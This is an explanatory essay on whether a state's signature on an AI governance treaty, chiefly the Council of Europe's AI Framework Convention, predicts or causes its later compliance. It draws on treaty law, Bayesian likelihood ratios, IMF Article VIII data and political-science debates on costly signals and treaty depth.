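# What signing an AI safety agreement reveals about a state's later compliance

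## How a state joins an agreement and what counts as compliance

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened the first legally binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty covers the effects AI may have on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and seven others signed that day. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026.

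Signing an AI safety agreement may change how a state behaves afterwards. It may also just pick out the states that would have behaved that way anyway, or observers may learn nothing from it because signing demands so little. Political scientists have argued over this for decades, mostly with evidence from treaties about money, human rights, war and nuclear weapons. Their findings are hard to use without some knowledge of treaty law, because a state joins a treaty through several separate acts, and the one that gets the most public attention binds the state least.

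### From negotiation to entry into force

The AI convention took five years to write. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) traces it to 2019, when the Council's member governments set up a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. That committee compared an ordinary convention, which sets concrete obligations and rights for individuals, with a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves each state wide discretion in applying them. The committee thought a framework would avoid detailed rules that might be premature and rigid rules that might obstruct innovation, and that states would be more willing to accept a looser text.

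The treaty's terms became looser during the negotiations. The first public draft, of June 2022, covered private companies as directly as public bodies and gave people specific rights, such as a right to human review. The draft of July 2023 dropped both. Civil society groups complained that the involvement of the United States had weakened the safeguards, but the drafting sessions were confidential and, as Stoyanova notes, the influence of any one state is hard to document. These changes matter for judging compliance later, because a state can comply with a treaty more easily if it bargained away a duty before signing.

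The next step is signing, which the treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) allows only for the Council's members, the EU and the 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiations. Five of those 11 have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. China did not take part in the negotiations, so it could not sign. After the treaty enters into force, the Council can invite other states to join, but only if every existing party agrees. The lack of a signature therefore reveals something about Australia, which was eligible to sign, but almost nothing about China.

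Ratification is the later act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. Some states use "acceptance" or "approval" instead, with the same legal effect. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010) stresses that ratification is voluntary and that a treaty binds only the states that have ratified it. In most countries the legislature has to agree, sometimes by more than a simple majority. A US president can sign a treaty alone but needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it. The EU needed the consent of the European Parliament, which gave it in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (European Interest, 2026).

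A treaty may not be in force even after a state ratifies it. The AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a fifth ratification on 10 January would bring it into force on 1 May. The EU has ratified, but it is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. As of October 2026, four more ratifications were needed, and the convention's rules bound nobody, including the EU.

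A state can usually reduce its obligations when it joins a treaty by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of part of the treaty for that state. The AI convention permits only one kind, which lets a federal state limit its obligations in matters that its constitution leaves to its provinces or states, provided the central government remains fully bound. Leaving is easier than joining, because a party can withdraw at any time, without giving a reason, by notifying the Council's Secretary General. The withdrawal takes effect after the same wait of just over three months.

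### What a signature alone obliges

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has not yet consented to be bound by it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes this kind of signature as a way to authenticate the text and express willingness to continue the treaty-making process. Signing does create one duty. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, a signatory must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty" (quoted in Kritsiotis, *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*). The same duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty and is waiting for it to enter into force, as the EU is now.

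This is a weak duty that only requires a signatory to refrain from defeating the agreement's purpose. The stated purpose of the AI convention is to make activities involving AI systems fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A signatory that passes no law, creates no regulator and carries on as before has failed to advance that purpose but has probably not defeated it.

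A state can also end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party, and a letter is enough. The best-known case involves the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. The United States signed it on 31 December 2000, in the last weeks of the Clinton administration. On 6 May 2002, the Bush administration informed the UN Secretary-General that the country did not intend to become a party and had no legal obligations arising from its signature. (The United States has also signed the Vienna Convention without ratifying it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.) No state has disowned its signature in this way in the declarations registered for the AI convention. But a new government could do so quickly, and a forecast based only on the signature has to allow for that.

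Many AI agreements do not reach this level of obligation. Governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. Because it is a political declaration, it has no ratification stage, never enters into force and is not covered by Article 18, so a government that ignores it breaks a political commitment without breaking the law.

The line between binding and non-binding texts is not entirely sharp. Simmons points out that treaties mix hard and soft language, with "must" in one article and "should" in the next, so two obligations in the same binding document can differ a good deal in stringency. The AI convention does this throughout. Most of its provisions use "shall", but often they require states only to "seek to ensure" something or to act "as appropriate", and the provision on controlled environments for testing AI only calls on states to act.

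### What the AI convention requires

Most of the convention's duties take one form: each party shall "adopt or maintain" measures towards some end. The ends include

- protecting human rights and democratic processes wherever public bodies use AI;
- transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content;
- accountability, equality, privacy and reliability;
- remedies, which means enough documentation for an affected person to contest a decision, and somewhere to complain;
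- a process for identifying and reducing risks, with testing before first use where appropriate.

States must also assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but the treaty names no such uses and leaves the decision to each state.

In the explanatory report that accompanies the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) explains that the word "maintain" allows a party to rely on laws it already has, and that new and existing measures may be equally sufficient. Measures other than laws, such as guidance, circulars and internal procedures, can also count. The Council also states that the treaty is intended to apply existing human rights obligations to AI, not to create new ones. A state with decent data protection and anti-discrimination law could plausibly ratify and change very little. This raises the question of depth, meaning how far an agreement requires a state to depart from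 what it would have done anyway.

Stoyanova is more charitable, arguing that highly abstract wording does not necessarily weaken obligations, because courts and governments have to read the text together with human rights law, and the convention's principles may in turn guide how that law develops. She may be right about European states that already answer to the European Court of Human Rights. Her argument is weaker for signatories outside that court's jurisdiction, such as the United States and Japan.

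The treaty does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. These exemptions matter to anyone worried mainly about the most capable AI systems, because they wholly or partly exclude military use, intelligence use and much of what happens inside a laboratory before release.

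The convention has unusual rules for private companies, which build nearly all of those systems. It applies in full to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, those measures may be voluntary. The state has to declare its choice when it signs or when it ratifies, and it can amend that declaration at any time. By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database showed three declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024. The other 18 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, have not declared a choice, so it isn't yet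 possible to tell from their signatures how they will treat private companies.

The treaty's checks on compliance are weak. Each party must report within two years of joining, and "periodically" after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public bodies and to address risks from private actors. A conference of the parties will decide the format, but it has no fixed timetable and its interpretations are not binding. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on. Each party must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, but this may sit inside a government department if it has enough distance from those it supervises. The treaty provides for no outside inspectors and no penalties. Lawyers at Bird & Bird, in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*, doubted the treaty's impact because they found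 the compliance mechanism vague. States opt in to every treaty, so this is a stronger objection than that of an analyst in the same article, who said the treaty is hardly binding because states opt in.

### Compliance, implementation and effectiveness

Compliance is behaviour that matches what an agreement requires, whether the state obeys out of conviction, obeys out of fear or never wanted to do what the agreement forbids. Implementation is putting an agreement into practice at home through laws, budgets and agencies. Effectiveness is how much the agreement changes behaviour or reduces the problem that led states to write it.

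Implementation, compliance and effect can each occur without the others. Under the AI convention, states are expected to seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Suppose a state passes a rule to that effect, but its benefits office ignores the rule and the government does nothing about it. The state has implemented the article without complying with it. A second state has had such a rule since 2020 and enforces it, so it complies fully, but the convention has had no effect there. A third state starts with nothing in place and brings half of its agencies into line because of the treaty. It is arguably in breach, yet the treaty has achieved more there than in the second state, so a count of compliant states would be a misleading measure of what the convention has achieved.

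Implementation and compliance are also hard to tell apart under this treaty, because so many of its duties are to have measures in place. A government can cite a statute as proof of good conduct, and critics have little to measure it against when the treaty uses words like "adequate" and "appropriate". Simmons makes the general point that precise wording leaves less room for plausible denial. Vague wording also raises recorded compliance, since few acts clearly violate it.

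A state that never joined a treaty may still act just as the text requires. Strictly speaking, this isn't compliance, because the state has no obligation under the treaty, but its conduct is the natural comparison for judging how joining affected the behaviour of member states.

### What a signature predicts and what it causes

The EU's ratification shows that joining an agreement can predict a party's behaviour without causing it. The EU passed its AI Act on 13 June 2024, twelve weeks before it signed the convention, and under the decision authorising its signature it will carry out the convention exclusively through that act and other EU law. An observer who knew only that the EU had ratified could correctly predict, with some confidence, that it would regulate private AI companies, but the ratification would not have caused that regulation. The convention may still have an effect later,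 for instance by giving people who oppose weakening the AI Act a legal argument, but that claim needs its own evidence.

Something similar may be true of the United States. When it signed the convention, its government said in a statement distributed by Publicnow (2024) that the country had long supported the convention's principles. If American agencies later respected those principles, the signature would have been an accurate sign of their conduct but not a reason for it.

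Simmons draws the same distinction in the academic literature. One family of theories treats ratification as a signal when it is politically difficult, because only governments that mean to comply will go through with it. She writes that such models "predict treaty compliance, but they do not explain it", because they leave open why some governments were committed in the first place. Measuring a treaty's causal effect is harder still. States do not ratify at random, so those that ratified may already have behaved differently from the rest before anyone signed, and Simmons describes the statistical remedies for this selection problem as highly imperfect. Studying only the parties to a treaty avoids comparing them with outsiders but cannot show what difference joining made. If outsiders adopt the treaty's norms, comparing them with the parties will understate its influence.

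An intelligence analyst who has to guess whether a rival will comply with an AI agreement only needs to know whether signing reliably predicts compliance, not whether it causes it. A foreign ministry deciding whether to spend five years negotiating an agreement needs to know what would happen without it.

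## When a signature should change a forecast

A signature helps an analyst predict whether a rival will comply with an agreement only if states that will comply sign at a different rate from states that will violate it. The analyst therefore needs to know both rates. If 90% of each group signs, a signature should not change the forecast, even though most compliant states sign.

Intelligence agencies teach their staff to make this comparison. Richards Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter in a 1999 CIA handbook, illustrates it with a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. Heuer also works through a partly invented case about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement is not useful evidence, since he could promise restraint and then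 attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are useful evidence, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something. A signature on an agreement can resemble either the statement or the broadcasts, depending on what the state has to give up to sign.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of eventual compliers that sign, divided by the share of eventual violators that sign. A ratio of 1 means the signature carries no information. A ratio of 3 means compliers are three times as likely to sign as violators. The ratio can fall below 1 if the states that plan to cheat are the keenest to join. Doctors use the same ratio to judge a diagnostic test, dividing the rate of true positives by the rate of false positives.

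Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when the probabilities are written as odds:

odds of compliance after seeing the signature = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose the ratio is 3, so a signature multiplies the odds of compliance by 3. An analyst who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. An analyst who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 3 to 9, or 25%. The signature is equally strong evidence for both analysts, but the second should still expect a violation.

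The starting probability can matter more than the ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American mortality in 2000, when about 2.4 million of 275 million people died. Those who died were ten times as likely as the survivors to be 75 or older. Yet a randomly chosen American of that age had only an 8% chance of dying that year, because the chance for the whole population was below 1%.

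### The ratio in the IMF data

Few treaties have records good enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, but the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) does. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) uses it to study compliance. A state that accepts Article VIII of the treaty promises, among other things, not to restrict current payments to other countries, such as payments for imports. The data cover up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997, with one observation per country per year.

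| | Signatory | Non-signatory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years without restrictions | 1,004 | 420 | 1,424 |
| Years with restrictions | 350 | 1,326 | 1,676 |
| Total | 1,354 | 1,746 | 3,100 |

Signatories kept payments free in 74% of their country-years, compared with 24% for non-signatories. The likelihood ratio compares signatories' share of the years without restrictions to their share of the years with restrictions. They account for 1,004 of the 1,424 years without restrictions (70.5%) and 350 of the 1,676 years with them (20.9%), so the likelihood ratio is 70.5 divided by 20.9, or about 3.4. Dividing 74 by 24 gives about 3.1, but that is the ratio of the two groups' rates of free payments, not the likelihood ratio.

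Bayes' rule reproduces the original percentages. Before an observer knows whether a country has signed, the odds of compliant behaviour are 1,424 to 1,676, or 0.85. If the country has signed, multiplying those odds by 3.4 gives 2.9, a probability of 74%. Non-signatories account for 29.5% of the years without restrictions and 79.1% of the years with them, a ratio of 0.37, so the probability for a country that hasn't signed falls to 24%.

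A ratio of 3.4 is useful but modest. It would raise a forecast of 10% to 27%, and one of 90% to 97%. There are good reasons to think it overstates what a signature on most agreements is worth.

The table's 3,100 entries cover at most 133 countries, so they provide much less evidence for the ratio than 3,100 independent cases would. A state that signed before 1967 and never restricted payments would count as 31 successes, although it may have made one decision and kept to it. Countries did tend to repeat what they had done the year before. In von Stein's statistical model, a restriction in the previous year shifted the prediction about five times as far as signatory status did.

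The IMF also vetted states before they signed. In its annual consultations, it pressed members to remove their payment restrictions and usually urged them to accept Article VIII only after they had done so. Among states that eventually signed, the share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% about four years before signing. Nobody vets a state's conduct in this way before it signs the Council of Europe's AI convention.

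A state joins Article VIII by notifying the IMF that it accepts the obligations, and it cannot formally take this back. In treaty law, that is closer to ratification than to signature, so the word "sign" is misleading here too. This means 3.4 is probably too high a benchmark for a signature that a government can give quickly and withdraw by letter.

### Signals that cost something

A government that plans to cheat gains by looking trustworthy, so it will readily make any promise that requires no sacrifice. Political scientists and economists have therefore looked for costly signals, meaning acts that require too great a sacrifice from a state that does not mean what it says.

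Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a threat or commitment credible. The first is sinking costs, which means spending money up front that cannot be recovered whatever happens next, as when a government mobilises troops. The second is tying hands, which means creating a penalty that the leader suffers only if they fail to follow through. Fearon's main example is the audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment.

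A government joining an agreement can sink costs by spending a year and much political capital getting the treaty through a divided parliament. It can also tie its hands by exposing itself to lawsuits, sanctions or angry voters if it later violates the treaty.

In Fearon's formal models, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands carries a greater risk of war. They never bluff with either kind of signal. If the same held for treaties, a sufficiently costly signature would always be sincere. But Fearon noted as a puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffing in the models does not seem to work in every actual case. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers part of an answer. Mobilising troops costs money and also makes victory more likely, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. In a model that includes both effects, a leader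 may bluff.

States break promises fairly often even in military alliances, where the stakes are high. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) cites a finding that alliance members failed to honour their commitments about 25% of the time when war broke out.

The timing of a cost also matters. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. Installment costs are fixed costs that a state will have to pay in the future, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory or, for an AI agreement, the salaries of a permanent oversight body. Reducible costs are ones that a state pays now and can offset later by keeping its word, like a deposit. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, whereas reducible costs worked even when they were low. Quek measured what observers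 believed and did not test whether they were right. Still, the results suggest that a small, non-refundable cost for joining an agreement would convince few people.

A signature is informative only if the burden of signing deters states that would violate the agreement but not those that would comply. Whether it does depends on what each group expects to gain from joining, so a heavy burden alone is not enough.

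### A small model of who signs

A simple model shows how this sorting works. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

A state that signs an agreement receives a benefit *b*, which might be praise, goodwill or a seat at later meetings. It then bears a burden *k* if it complies, or an expected penalty *qF* if it violates the agreement, where *q* is the chance that others detect the violation and *F* is the penalty if they do. A state that doesn't sign neither gains nor loses anything.

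Once a state has signed, it complies if *k*, its loss from complying, is less than *qF*, its loss from violating. Otherwise it violates. Knowing this in advance, it signs if *b* is greater than the smaller of *k* and *qF*.

Suppose three states would each gain 4 from signing but have different costs of compliance. The numbers in brackets are each state's net benefit.

| State | Cost of complying (*k*) | Expected penalty of 2 | Expected penalty of 6 |
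|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 0 | signs and complies (4) | signs and complies (4) |
| Hesitant | 3 | signs and violates (2) | signs and complies (1) |
| Unwilling | 8 | signs and violates (2) | stays out (0) |

When the expected penalty is 2, all three states sign but only one complies. The hesitant state violates the agreement because it would lose 3 by complying and only 2 by violating, and it still has a net gain. Because all three sign, the likelihood ratio is 1, so an observer who gave each state a one-in-three chance of complying before the signing should keep that estimate afterward.

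With an expected penalty of 6, two states sign and both comply, so a signature is now perfect evidence of compliance. The unwilling state doesn't sign because its losses would exceed the benefit of signing by at least 2, whether it then complied or violated the agreement.

The willing state behaves the same way in both cases. The hesitant state complies only because of the higher penalty, so the agreement has constrained it, while the unwilling state has screened itself out. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that real treaties should both constrain and screen. Governments and their domestic opponents foresee the consequences of breaking a commitment, so the opponents resist ratification harder. If a treaty can make states comply, governments that do not expect to comply should be reluctant to join.

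In the model, a signature becomes informative only when the expected penalty exceeds the benefit of signing. Below that point, any state can sign, violate the agreement, incur the penalty and still gain. If the expected penalty is 3.5, the hesitant state now complies because it loses only 3 by complying, but the unwilling state still signs and violates. The higher penalty has improved behaviour, but an observer still learns nothing from a signature because all three states have signed.

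Rewards for joining have the opposite effect. If the expected penalty is 6 and other governments raise the benefit of signing from 4 to 7, for instance by offering aid, the unwilling state signs, violates the agreement and still gains 1. Its signature adds a member but makes signing weaker evidence that a state will comply. The governments offering the reward can avoid this if they can take it back from states they catch cheating, because losing it then becomes part of *F*.

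Real agreements will not sort states this cleanly. In the model, each government knows its own costs and the expected penalty, and neither changes. In practice, a government may misjudge its chance of being caught, or a rival may pull ahead and make compliance a greater disadvantage. An election may bring in a government with different priorities. Some states that signed in good faith will therefore violate the agreement, even if the penalty is high. Inspections can raise *q*, and courts and voters can raise *F*, but for most treaties nobody can measure either with much confidence.

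### The cost of ratifying

So far the model has no state that complies with an agreement without joining it. Adding a fixed cost of ratifying makes such states possible, because a state then joins only if it expects to gain more than that from membership.

A fourth state could be a sincere non-signatory. Like the willing state, it would lose nothing by complying, but its government would lose 5 getting the treaty through a hostile upper house and gain only 4 from joining. The government therefore doesn't try to join, but it goes on behaving as the treaty requires.

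A missing signature is harder to interpret when some sincere states don't sign. With an expected penalty of 6, two states now stay outside the agreement, the unwilling one and the sincere one, so half of the non-signatories behave as the agreement requires. An observer can therefore no longer infer much from a refusal to sign, though a signature is as informative as before because every signatory still complies.

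Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, uses the term "false negatives" for governments that support a treaty's aims but don't ratify it, and treats the United States as the clearest example. For decades the United States did not ratify the main UN covenant on civil and political rights, although the covenant closely resembles the American Bill of Rights. Simmons attributes such failures to ratify to three obstacles that have little to do with whether a government supports the treaty.

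- **Legislatures.** In some countries the executive can ratify alone, and in others parliament debates the treaty but does not vote. Where a treaty needs the approval of two chambers, or a supermajority, a government that expects to lose may never submit it.
- **Federalism.** Human rights treaties often reach into matters that a constitution leaves to states or provinces. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee held that a Tasmanian law against sex between men violated the civil and political rights covenant. Two years later Australia gave its state governments more say before it ratifies treaties.
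- **Courts.** In common law countries, where judges make much of the law through precedent, a treaty can fit badly with existing rules. Governments also find it hard to predict or reverse what independent judges will do with it.

A government may hesitate to ratify a treaty because its courts would enforce it, while a government that controls its judges can ratify without much worry. In this respect, the more reluctant government may be the one that would comply. Observers should therefore expect a federal state with a strong upper house and independent courts, such as the United States, to have a worse ratification record than its conduct would suggest.

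These burdens fall mainly on certain kinds of state. A burden on every state that joins works differently, and can even take the place of a penalty. If the three original states face an expected penalty of only 2, and joining takes 3 from each state's payoff, the willing state still gains 1 by joining. The hesitant and unwilling states would each have gained 2 by signing and violating, but with the burden they would lose 1, so they stay out and only the state that will comply joins.

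Martin reaches a similar result in a fuller model, in which a second state decides whether to cooperate with the newcomer. If joining demands little, unreliable states join alongside reliable ones and cheat whoever trusts them. If it demands too much, nobody joins. Within a range between these extremes, only reliable states join, so a partner can safely cooperate with any state that does. Von Stein thinks Article VIII may have worked this way, with the effort needed to qualify keeping out states that would not have complied.

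In Martin's model, when membership reveals nothing, a partner should cooperate only if the probability that the newcomer is reliable exceeds the partner's loss from being cheated divided by the sum of that loss and its gain from successful cooperation. If the loss is three times the gain, the probability must be above 75%. Even a signature with the IMF's ratio of 3.4 would raise a forecast of 50% to 77%, just above that threshold.

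The drawback of an entry cost, compared with a penalty, is that it may not change behaviour. In the three-state example, the charge of 3 shows observers which state will comply, but that state would have behaved well anyway. The expected penalty of 6 leads the hesitant state to join and comply. Negotiators who mainly want to know whom to trust might reasonably prefer a demanding entry procedure, but they need a penalty if they want to change conduct.

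### When nearly every state signs

If almost every state signs an agreement, violators must sign at nearly the same rate as compliers, unless there are hardly any violators. Suppose that 100 of 200 states will comply and that 190 sign. A signature is most informative if all ten non-signatories are future violators. Even then, 100% of compliers and 90% of violators have signed, so compliers are only about 1.1 times as likely to sign. A signature therefore raises a 50% forecast of compliance to just under 53%.

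In that best case a refusal to sign would be damning, but actual refusals are seldom so easy to interpret. By the mid-1990s only five countries had not ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. As Simmons notes, two of them were the United States and Switzerland, both highly federal and neither an obvious danger to children. (Switzerland ratified in 1997.) Meanwhile, Burundi, Uzbekistan and Cambodia had ratified all six core human rights treaties Simmons studied, including this one. Simmons describes the convention's enforcement provisions as weak and many of its obligations as aspirational. That fits the model, in which every state signs if the expected penalty is smaller than the benefit and ratifying is little burden.

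Other human rights treaties spread more slowly. The civil and political rights covenant took ten years to collect the 35 ratifications it needed to enter into force. After about 20 years, slightly over half of the world's countries had ratified the convention against torture. Simmons takes the slow pace as evidence that ratification is a burden, since governments would otherwise have ratified at once to collect the praise. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't show that the burden kept out insincere governments in particular, because a crowded parliamentary calendar, for example, delays sincere ones too.

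### What the forecaster already knew

Analysts usually know what a state has done before, and a signature should change their forecast only if it adds to that knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that the weight of evidence always depends on what a person already believes. For treaties, the likelihood ratio therefore has to come from comparing states with similar records.

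Another invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose 100 of 200 states have a good record on some issue, and 90 of these will comply with an agreement on it. The other 100 have a poor record, and 10 of them will comply. Suppose also that 80% of the states with good records sign, as do 20% of those with poor records, and within each group future compliers and future violators sign at the same rate.

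Across all 200 states, 74% of compliers and 26% of violators sign, so compliers are 2.8 times as likely to sign. An analyst who knows nothing else about a state should therefore raise the forecast of compliance from 50% to 74% on seeing its signature. An analyst who knows the state's record already has a forecast of 90% or 10%, and the signature should not change it, because compliers and violators with the same record are equally likely to sign. Multiplying the odds by 2.8 would raise those forecasts to 96% and 24%, which is too high because it counts the record twice.

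The IMF's ratio of 3.4 has the same flaw. By the time a state accepted Article VIII, anyone following its payments policy could usually see that it had been removing restrictions for years. Von Stein found that, after controlling for economic conditions and past restrictions, states in the four years before signing behaved no differently from states that had already signed.

The signature still had some predictive value, however. In von Stein's standard model, signatories were less likely to restrict payments than non-signatories, even with economic conditions and the recent record held constant. Von Stein attributes much of this remaining gap to things outsiders cannot measure, such as how committed a government is to open markets, while Simmons and Hopkins attribute more of it to the treaty itself. A forecaster does not have to settle this disagreement. If von Stein is right, the signature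 is useful evidence even if the treaty changed very little, because it revealed something about the government that its published record did not.

How much a signature reveals therefore varies from state to state. Anyone who already knew about the EU's AI Act learned little from the EU signing the AI convention. A signature from a government with no AI law and no history of regulating the technology could change a forecast more. To judge how much that signature reveals, an analyst would have to find governments in a similar position that had the same chance to sign but didn't, and then ask what disadvantages signing would have had for them.

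## Agreements that ask for little

How much a state loses by signing depends first on how much the agreement requires it to change. A state that already meets the terms loses nothing and will almost certainly comply. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that this explains much of the good compliance record of treaties. They define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so they suggest estimating it from conduct at the time of signing or from the trend in earlier years.

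### Why high compliance may mean easy terms

The argument has five steps.

1. States choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to keep breaking.
2. Existing treaties are therefore mostly ones that states find easy to keep.
3. Where each state gains from the others' restraint but would gain more by cheating, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as a treaty gets deeper.
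4. Deeper treaties of this kind need heavier punishment to hold.
5. High compliance with little punishment may therefore show only that states have avoided deep treaties.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the first two steps with school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% did any harm. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, hears similarly few mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music. Counting treaty violations has the same flaw as her comparison unless the count accounts for how hard each treaty is to comply with.

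A model of two trading countries illustrates the third and fourth steps. Without a treaty, each charges tariffs of 100%. With one, either country can gain by cheating until the other suspends the treaty. A suspension of two periods is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. The deepest cut that can survive is about 37%, and only if a single violation ends cooperation for good. These figures depend on the model's assumed payoffs, so the numbers matter less than the pattern that deeper cuts need longer suspensions. That pattern applies only when countries can gain by cheating. Countries that only need to agree on a common radio frequency gain nothing by cheating, so a treaty between them can work without punishment.

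The fifth step depends on evidence that weakly enforced treaties are shallow, and Downs and colleagues find much of it in arms control. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second, in 1979, allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

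The 1991 START treaty is harder to reconcile with this theory. It cut the warheads it covered by about 40% and had no formal provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts look deep only in comparison with the conduct of a Soviet system that was disappearing. This is plausible, but it shows a weakness of the theory. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty, so the theory's defenders can reclassify an awkward case as shallow.

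Trade fits better. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings take effect unless every member rejects them.

### The managerial view

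Downs and colleagues were answering what they call the managerial school, which treats non-compliance as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. Chayes and Chayes (1993) make the school's case in *On Compliance*. They concede that nobody can verify how well states comply in general, so they adopt a "propensity to comply" as a working assumption. They give three reasons for it: governments save effort by following an existing rule instead of recalculating their interests each time, they have already shaped the treaty to suit those interests, and their officials feel bound by law.

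When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes think the usual cause is one of these:

- **Ambiguity.** The 1972 US-Soviet treaty on missile defence required early-warning radars to be on the "periphery" of a country. The Soviet Union built some up to 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably within the rule.
- **Incapacity.** Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise.
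- **Delay.** A treaty may require changes to whole industries, so a check in the early years will find many states in breach.

They accept that states sometimes cheat and that some governments joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of keeping them. They also accept much of the selection argument, since they expect a state to settle for a looser text if it doubts it can comply.

Chayes and Chayes support their view that wilful violation is rare by citing a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane. He found only forty interesting cases in two centuries of American foreign policy in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. The low number could equally mean that the United States seldom promised anything inconvenient.

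### Observations that would separate the two views

The two schools make different predictions about which states violate treaties, how they do it and what stops them.

| | If the managerial school is right | If Downs and colleagues are right |
|---|---|---|
| Typical violators | Poor or badly organised states | Any state with much to gain, including capable ones |
| Clauses they break | Vague or newly adopted ones | Costly ones, even when clear |
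| Openness | They explain or defend their conduct | They often conceal it |
| What improves compliance | Money, advice and clearer rules | A higher expected penalty |
| Deep treaties without enforcement | Common and mostly kept | Rare or widely broken |

The missing ozone reports fit the managerial explanation, but violations of fishing agreements appear to have been deliberate. Downs and colleagues report that rich states, which could have afforded to monitor their fleets, were often the main violators of catch limits because they saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while others ignored the rules. The naval treaty that the main sea powers signed in Washington in 1922 provides another example. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and a state that had merely misread a clause would have had no reason to misreport the ship's size.

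The rules on oil tankers show how hard it can be to tell the explanations apart. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. But an inspector can see a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, so detection and punishment improved together.

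Downs and colleagues present their cases as counterexamples and do not claim they are typical. Neither side has measured what share of violations is deliberate, so a forecaster has to ask what a state would gain by breaking the particular agreement. Inability to comply would be a weak excuse for breaking a limit on advanced AI, since a state that can build the largest systems can also refrain from building them.

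### A cap on training runs

An agreement's depth, meaning how much it requires a state to change its behavior, affects what a signature reveals. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and engineers can measure its size by the number of operations. Suppose the largest run a state plans has size X, and other governments propose a cap on run size.

If the cap is 10X, the state can carry out its plan using only a tenth of its allowance. An observer can predict with near certainty that the state will comply, but could have done so without the signature. Signing is not evidence of restraint, because a state unwilling to give up even one operation would also sign.

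If the cap is X/10, the state must give up nine-tenths of its planned run, and governments will differ in how much they mind. As in the earlier model of who signs, those that mind most will stay out if the expected penalty exceeds the benefit of signing, so a signature is strong evidence that a government will keep to the cap. If the penalty is smaller than the benefit, those governments will sign and cheat, and lowering the cap will only produce violations, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

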